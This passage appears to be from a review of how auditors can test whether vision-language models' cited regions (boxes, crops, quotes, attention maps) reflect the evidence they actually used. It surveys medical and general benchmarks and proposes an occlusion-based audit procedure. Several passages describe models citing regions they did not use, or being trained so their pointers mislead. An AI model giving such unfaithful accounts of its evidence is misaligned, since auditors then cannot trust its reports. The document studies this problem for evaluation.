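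| Model | Evidence found, coordinates (%) | Evidence found, quotes (%) | Correct answers lacking good evidence, coordinates (%) | Correct answers lacking good evidence, quotes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3 | 39.9 | 97.0 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 1.3 | 34.9 | 92.1 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.0 | 25.9 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.1 | 46.9 | 82.1 | 40.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.3 | 29.9 | 95.9 | 48.0 |
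| Gemma-4-31B | 7.8 | 44.5 | 87.1 | 38.6 |

In some of these failures, the model cited no readable box. Qwen3-VL-30B wrote one in only 33.1% of its responses, and often described the location in words instead.

The two studies explain the failures differently. Ma and colleagues found that imprecise boxes caused only 1% to 5% of failures, while citing the wrong page or element caused 35% to 52%. But a model can identify the right paragraph and still draw the box around the wrong one, and the improvement with quotes suggests that this happens often. This also fits Kang and colleagues' finding that attention heads in LLaVA-1.5 located objects for which the model could not write accurate box coordinates.

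Quotes don't prove that the model used the passage, however. In a control, Liu, Zhang and Xiao gave the matching software the question and the model's answer without a quote. The software found 32.5% to 42.8% of the evidence, and for three of the six models it did better than it had with quotes. Software can thus find a supporting passage after the model has answered. Such a passage helps a reader check the answer, but the model may have taken the answer from somewhere else. The software also returns a region for every quote, including quotes the model invented.

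Training can improve the regions a model cites without using labelled regions. Reinforcement learning reduced the share of Qwen3-VL-8B's correct answers that lacked good evidence from 41.2% to 28.4%. The trained model also cited more than twice as many regions per response, and when limited to the original number, it no longer found more of the evidence than the untrained model.

### Written and internal pointers compared

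| | Written boxes and crops | Internal pointers |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The response, even from a closed model | Usually the model's weights |
| Readability | A definite region, often tied to a statement | A map that varies with the layer and heads |
| Testing | Edit the image or swap the crop | Also mask or steer individual heads |
| How it can mislead | The model cites one region and uses another | Later layers ignore what a head reads |

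Written pointers are much easier to get and to read, and they allow some checks that need no access to the model. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used object detectors and similar tools to check the visual claims in eight models' reasoning about videos and navigation. Models with more supported claims kept more of their accuracy on unfamiliar data (a correlation of 0.83). These checks measure whether the text agrees with the images, but a model can write text that agrees with them without basing its answer on that text.

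A written box is probably more likely than attention to misrepresent which region the model used. The model generates the box as text, so it can learn to write the box people expect without using that region for its answer. An attention weight at least controls how much one head draws from a patch, although Heo and colleagues showed with classifiers that training can make internal pointers misleading too. A crop falls between the two, because the model chooses it in writing and then receives it as input. An auditor who controls the cropping program can swap the crop and measure the effect on the answer without reading any activations.

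### Answering only from the selected region

Removing everything outside the cited regions before a model answers rules out the most obvious other source for its answer, the rest of the image. *SciEGQA* (2025), a benchmark of scientific documents, does this with two models. One draws boxes on the page, and a separate, fixed model answers from the cropped regions. The crops are then a complete record of the visual evidence the answering model received.

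Answering from the crops alone can lower accuracy. GPT-4o answered 59.4% of V\* questions correctly from DeepEyes's crops, while DeepEyes scored about 89% with the whole image available. Part of the gap may come from the difference in models.

The answering model can also ignore the crop and guess from the question. In an example from *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model asked about cows' food kept answering "hay" as the image became blurrier, although the correct label was "grains". Checking several crops may not expose this guessing, because a model can repeat the same mistake on every crop, as *Evidence-Calibrated Selective Decoding for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026) warns.

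Choosing the crop's edges is difficult too. A rectangle around a train usually includes some rails, so the model can still use them as a shortcut. A tighter crop can remove something the question refers to. If the question is what stands to the left of a blue car, a crop of that object alone leaves out the car. *Evidence-Calibrated Selective Decoding for Reliable Visual Question Answering* keeps the whole image for this reason, but this again lets the model answer from outside the selected evidence.

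Even a clean crop carries information about how it was chosen. If the selecting model recognizes a train by its rails and then crops the locomotive, the answering model may rely only on the locomotive, but the rails determined which crop it received. A crop's coordinates can also carry information. In *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model received each crop with its position and answered much more accurately from correct crops than from random ones. For a question about where an object is, the position alone could supply the answer.

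Selecting visual tokens instead of pixels leaves another gap, because the encoder computes each token from the whole image, so a token can carry information from outside its region. Ge and colleagues tested this on questions that models had answered incorrectly from a reduced image but correctly with a good crop. Given only the evidence region's original tokens, the models answered 13% to 27% correctly. With tokens from a random region of the same size, they still answered 6% to 16% correctly. Lucky guesses or information that had spread between patches may explain some of these correct answers. Cropping the pixels before encoding keeps information from outside the crop out of the tokens.

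A model can also depend on the right crop but misread it, as Gropl and colleagues found even with detailed close-ups. The pointer is then faithful even though the answer is wrong. To check for such cases, *SIEVES* (2026) trains a selector that helps decide whether to accept an answer. The selector learns from another model's judgments of whether the crop supports the answer. This should catch a model that answers "cat" and cites a crop of a dog. It would not catch a model that guesses correctly without using the crop it cites, because the crop would still support the answer.

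## What an auditor can check with a pointer

The checks an auditor can run depend on how much of the system they can access. Each level in the table includes the ones above it.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Compare written boxes, crops and quotes with the image | Whether the answer depended on them |
| Editable inputs | Hide, keep or swap parts of the image and ask again | Which parts of the model carried the information |
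| Attention records | Compare attention maps with the results of those edits | Whether later layers used what a head read |
| Full weights | Disable or steer heads, compute gradients, train copies with a planted shortcut | Reliance on cues that nobody thought to test |

An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can tell when a pointer is wrong, but not whether the model used the evidence it points to. *RAPTOR+* (2026) tested models that read cancer referral documents and draw a box around the source of each field. Claude Opus 4.6 supplied boxes for 81.9% of the fields, but its audit precision, one of the paper's measures of correct grounding, was 1.0%. An auditor could see these errors by opening the documents. A box around the right source would pass the same inspection even if the model had never used that source.

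Editing the input adds the most, because it lets the auditor test whether the model's answer depends on a region of the image without seeing inside the model. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) used this approach on CheXagent, a chest X-ray model that doesn't expose its attention to the image. The study hid either the box a radiologist had drawn or a random region of the same size. On one dataset, hiding the radiologist's box lowered the model's margin in favour of its answer by 0.568 more than hiding the random region did. On another, the difference was 0.038, indistinguishable from zero.

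### What providers of leading models expose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their leading models on their own servers and return answers without the weights or attention maps. Outside auditors therefore work by editing inputs and examining outputs. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 accepts images at their original dimensions, which helps when an edit covers only a small detail.

Answer probabilities are harder to get. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a March 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message from the GPT-5 series that log probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer obtained them from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 by turning reasoning off, which may change how the model reaches its answer. OpenAI now recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning tasks, and the same restriction probably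 applies to it.

An auditor can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. Large effects show up in a few runs. If hiding a region lowers the probability of an answer from 0.90 to 0.35, that answer would appear about 18 times in 20 runs with the region visible and about 7 times in 20 runs with it hidden. Reliably detecting a fall from 0.90 to 0.86 would take about a thousand runs of each version.

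*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a radiology model that produces a gradient map for each word of its answer, so a user can see separate regions for "left" and "effusion". On one set of chest X-rays, the map fell in the correct region 90.2% of the time, while the answers were correct 61.2% of the time. The developers take this as evidence of genuine grounding, but a map that simply highlighted the finding named in the question would also score well, even if the answer didn't depend on that region. Comparing how the answers change when the region is hidden and when a matched control region is hidden would help settle which explanation is correct.

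### Whether people find shortcuts from maps

Many reviewers will look at a map and judge from it whether the model used something it shouldn't have. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using three planted shortcuts: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each shortcut accompanied a single class in training. The tag, for example, appeared on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

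To confirm that a model had learned a shortcut, the researchers added the shortcut to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the model's answer switched to the shortcut's class. They called a model spurious if its answer switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if its answer switched less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class.

The researchers then compared heatmaps of tagged images with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. On dog photographs, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 for the spurious model and 0.76 for the normal one, so a reviewer who saw the tag highlighted could not tell whether the model used it. On hand X-rays, the scores were 0.65 and 0.56, so the spurious model scored slightly higher, as it should. The maps did poorly on the blurred background even when the researchers knew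 to look for it.

An auditor who doesn't know about a tag may also inspect only images without one, where no map can mark it.

The researchers also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend deploying a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned half of the study's groups about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median rating.

| Shown to participants | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
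|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

People who saw the heatmaps rated the spurious model 3 instead of 4. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, they became less sure of the model but did not reject it. Adding a warning did not lower the rating further. Only people who had both a warning and scores for named concepts, including the shortcut itself, tended to reject the model. About half of the participants had never trained a model, so specialists might do better.

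*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may reveal unknown shortcuts. But it compares explanations from spurious and clean models, and an auditor with a single deployed model has no clean version. More recent medical audits have involved radiologists, but mainly to mark evidence or answer the same questions as the models, so these audits don't show whether doctors can spot a shortcut from a heatmap.

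### Audits of models on medical images

In *Auditing Frontier Vision-Language Models for Trustworthy Medical VQA*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether leading models can place accurate boxes on medical scans. They used 418 requests, such as "Locate the liver", with annotated answers. Average IoU ranged from 0.11 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.24 for GPT-5.5, compared with 0.10 for a box placed at the centre of every image. For the smallest quarter of targets, GPT-5.5 scored only 0.06. When a request named the left or right side, GPT-5.1 put 42 of its 56 boxes in the wrong half of the image, while GPT-5.5 made no such errors.

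Such boxes are a poor guide to small lesions, which are often what an auditor most needs to test.

The researchers also cropped the images to the correct box before asking a question. GPT-5.5's accuracy on questions with short, fixed answers fell from 80.1% to 68.6%, and the other three models in this test also did worse, though GPT-5.1 lost only 0.2 points. The paper's May version had reported improvements from correct crops, but it used mostly different models and included questions for which it kept the whole image. The July result is a reason for caution about any test that keeps only one region, because a worse answer may mean that the model needed the surroundings or that the crop looked unfamiliar, even if the model normally uses the region.

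*MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited 16 models using only edited inputs and multiple-choice answers. Radiologists marked the region needed to answer each of 300 questions, and the researchers then greyed out either that region or everything else. With the region hidden, the correct option was usually that the image was insufficient.

The grounding score is accuracy with only the region visible minus accuracy with the region hidden. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 49.5 points, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 22.9 and GPT-5.5 scored 12.0. A radiologist scored only 4.5, because a careful reader does well on both versions. A model that guesses when the region is hidden can get a higher score than one that responds that it can't tell, so an auditor should look at the two accuracies separately. The suite also has no edit that hides a region of the same size elsewhere in the image.

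Guessing of this kind is common. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that frontier models still reported between 36.8% and 66.2% of lesions after researchers had erased them from the images.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, did include matched controls. On 452 X-rays where a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding, they blacked out the box, a same-sized region at a comparable position (usually the mirror image on the other side of the chest), or one in a corner. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that changed.

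| Model | Marked region hidden | Comparable region hidden | Corner hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 9.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 13.5 | 9.8 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first three models depended on the marked region to some extent, but the measured amount varies with the control. Corners often show little anatomy, so hiding them does less damage and makes the marked region look more important. For Qwen3-VL-32B, hiding the marked region had an effect 7.7 points larger than hiding the corner, but only 4.0 points larger than hiding the comparable region.

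When the marked region was hidden, each model still correctly answered at least two thirds of the questions it had originally gotten right. The rates were similar on images with only one box, so the result isn't explained by the images where a second box for the same finding stayed visible.

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question and was always correct, because every finding in this set was present. Using a wider set of questions, Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether models relied on the image by swapping each X-ray for one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. LLaVA-Med-7B never changed a correct answer, whereas the systems that used the image changed 48% to 60% of theirs. Any heatmap for LLaVA-Med-7B would have explained an answer that the image did not influence, so an auditor should try swapping the image before reading a pointer.

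### A procedure for testing one answer

Suppose a model answers "train", the swap has shown that it uses images, and its pointer marks the locomotive. The auditor can then proceed as follows:

1. Read the pointer and record the marked region before running any tests.
2. Hide the marked region and measure the probability of "train".
3. Hide several other regions, one at a time, matched for size and for how much detail they contain.
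4. Keep only the marked region and hide everything else.
5. Search the rest of the image for other evidence.

The table gives invented results for the whole image and for steps 2 to 4.

| Test | Probability of "train" | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.90 | The model strongly favours "train", for unknown reasons |
| Marked region hidden | 0.35 | This edit cost the answer 0.55 |
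| Matched controls hidden, on average | 0.86 | Hiding an equal area elsewhere costs about 0.04, so 0.51 of the drop goes beyond ordinary damage |
| Only the marked region kept | 0.60 | The region supports the answer, but less strongly than the whole image does |

The gap between 0.35 and 0.86 is good evidence that the answer depended on the marked region, though a box around the locomotive may include some rails. The auditor should repeat the test, hiding the region in a different way, in case the first edit added a cue.

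An auditor who records only the average of the control results can miss evidence that the pointer left out. If five controls give 0.90, 0.89, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.70, their average is 0.86. The last control lowered the answer's score by 0.20, so that region may contain such evidence.

How to interpret the 0.60 depends on the probability the model gives "train" on a completely grey image. If that is 0.10, the marked region adds a great deal, but if it is 0.55, the region adds almost nothing by itself. The missing 0.30 could be due to losing evidence elsewhere in the image, or to the model seeing an unusual, mostly grey image. Repeating the test with a different region of the same size would help the auditor interpret the result.

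If the probability on the grey image were low, the auditor could report that the answer to this question depended heavily on the marked region and may also have drawn on the rest of the image. The auditor would need further tests before extending that result to other photographs. In the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, hiding the marked region changed 72.1% of Gemma-4-26B's correct answers on X-rays taken from behind the patient, but 21.0% of those on X-rays taken from the front. The two groups contained different mixes of findings, which may explain part of the gap.

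### Searching inside and outside the marked region

A pointer can greatly reduce the number of tests an auditor has to run. If the auditor divides an image into a 10 by 10 grid, hiding each cell in turn takes 100 tests, and hiding every pair of cells takes another 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950. If a pointer narrows the search to ten cells, the auditor needs only 10 single-cell tests and 45 pair tests. At 20 runs per test on a closed model, the total falls from 101,000 runs to 1,100.

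Hiding regions in pairs matters because one piece of evidence can substitute for another. Suppose hiding the rails alone lowers the probability of "train" from 0.90 to 0.84, about the same drop as hiding a typical control. Hiding the locomotive alone lowers it to 0.35, and hiding both lowers it to 0.05. Hiding the rails therefore lowers the probability by only 0.06 when the locomotive is visible, but by 0.30 when it is hidden. An auditor who hid only one region at a time would probably have dismissed the rails.

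A pointer doesn't save an auditor any work if it marks the wrong parts of the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan checked attention maps by hiding each of 256 patches in turn and recording how much the answer's margin fell. In three versions of MedGemma and in Qwen3-VL-8B, patches with more attention tended to matter slightly less, with average correlations between −0.05 and −0.17. For these models, an auditor who started with the patches that got the most attention would have done a little worse than one who chose patches at random.

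These maps averaged attention over all heads in a range of layers and read it at the last text token. A different choice of heads or tokens might give better pointers for the same models. The correlations were slightly positive for MedGemma on a second dataset, at 0.05 to 0.06. Hiding one small patch at a time can also miss evidence spread over several patches.

A greater danger is that a pointer marks some of the real evidence but omits the shortcut. An auditor who tests only the ten marked cells will hide the locomotive but never the rails, and the large drop that results will appear to confirm the pointer. Testing more of the marked cells would make the auditor more confident without helping them find the missing shortcut.

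Auditors should therefore use some of their tests on cells the pointer did not mark. Suppose a shortcut fills 5 of the 90 unmarked cells. An auditor who tests 20 of the 90 at random has about a 72% chance of including at least one of the five, though hiding only one may not change the model's answer.

Restoring larger blocks can speed up the search. The auditor starts with only the marked region visible, then restores each half of the remaining image in turn. If the probability rises from 0.60 to 0.85 with the lower half restored, the auditor divides that half in two and repeats the test. Seven rounds are enough to narrow 90 cells to one if a single cell explains the rise. The method can fail if the answer depends on evidence from both halves, so random pairs are still useful.

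An auditor can also check whether the pointer falls on a likely shortcut. *MedQA-MM* (2026) catalogues such cues in medical images, including arrows and circles drawn around a lesion, measurement marks, tubes and catheters, and the labels on portable X-rays. Some cues can't be tested by covering a region. For example, centring an image on a lesion reveals the lesion's location, so the auditor would have to shift the frame instead.

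### Validating a pointer before use

An auditor can find out how often a pointer misses a shortcut by testing it on models whose reliance on the shortcut is already known. To create such models, the auditor can use planted tags, as Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did. The auditor trains one copy of a model on images where a tag always accompanies one class, and another copy on images where the tag appears equally often with every class. The auditor then adds the tag to new images to confirm which copy responds to it. A useful pointer should mark the tag only for the copy that relies on it.

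The auditor must test both copies. With only the first, the gradient maps on dog photographs would have looked like a success because they highlighted the tag. The auditor should also plant several kinds of shortcut, including a diffuse one, such as a blurred background, and one that works only as a substitute for the object.

This requires access to the model's weights, or a provider willing to train the copies. The results may also be too favourable, because a planted tag is usually a clearer and stronger cue than a natural shortcut. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) instead validates pointers by editing regions of real X-rays. The method covers only correct answers to yes-or-no questions. According to the paper, chest X-rays are the only kind of medical image with both large sets of expert annotations and suitable public editing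 tools.

The auditor should repeat the validation after each round of training. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on medical answers alone, its accuracy on questions with short, fixed answers rose from 64.6% to 77.1%, but it no longer gave a readable box for any of the 418 location requests. Adding examples with shuffled boxes brought the boxes back, so the model would have passed a check that only counted them, but their average IoU was only 0.02. Using correct boxes instead raised the average IoU to 0.39 and kept the improvement in accuracy.

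Training can also change how much a model uses the image. In Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, a medical model trained with reinforcement learning on images and text was the most accurate of the three versions tested, at 58.8%. But swapping the image changed only 39.8% of its answers, down from 48.2% before that training. A pointer validated on the earlier version might mark the same regions in the trained model, even though the answers depend on them less.

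An auditor may not know when a provider has updated a closed model. Chen and colleagues note that a provider can change the weights behind a product name, and they recorded the exact model identifier and the month of each run. Repeating a small set of earlier tests could help reveal unannounced changes.

At least one test should stay out of training, because a measure that developers have rewarded is no longer independent evidence. For example, if the reward relied on grey patches, the auditor could replace the object with realistic content, or use a planted shortcut that the developers haven't seen. The auditor needs to keep the results from guiding later training, or the test will gradually become another training target.

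*Sparse Groundings* gives each claim a card listing the property tested, the controls, the method and the verdict, and auditors could record their results in the same format. A card for a pointer could also list the model version and the kinds of image tested, so that readers don't apply the result to a system or task the test didn't cover.

### The case for using pointers now

The best argument for pointers is that an auditor can benefit from one without trusting it, because the evidence for the conclusion still comes from the edits. A correct pointer can save thousands of tests, while a wrong one wastes a few dozen. Pointers are most valuable with open-weight models and large numbers of images, where testing every pair of regions would be impractical. They can also help confirm a suspected shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues found that heatmaps marked a visible tag in models known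 to rely on it, although a highlighted tag still needed a separate test.

The strongest argument against pointers is that the important evidence comes from editing the image, which often doesn't require a pointer. On an open model, it is practical to hide each of an image's 256 patches in turn, and swapping the whole image needs no pointer. With leading closed models, the auditor usually has only written boxes, which are least accurate for small targets. A convincing map may also persuade a busy reviewer to skip the tests, and the 2022 user study gives little reason to think the reviewer would spot the problem by looking at the map.

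On balance, auditors can reasonably use pointers now to choose what to test, as long as they reserve some tests for the rest of the image. Maps that look right are not a good enough reason to approve a model, even if the pointer passed validation on an earlier version of the model.
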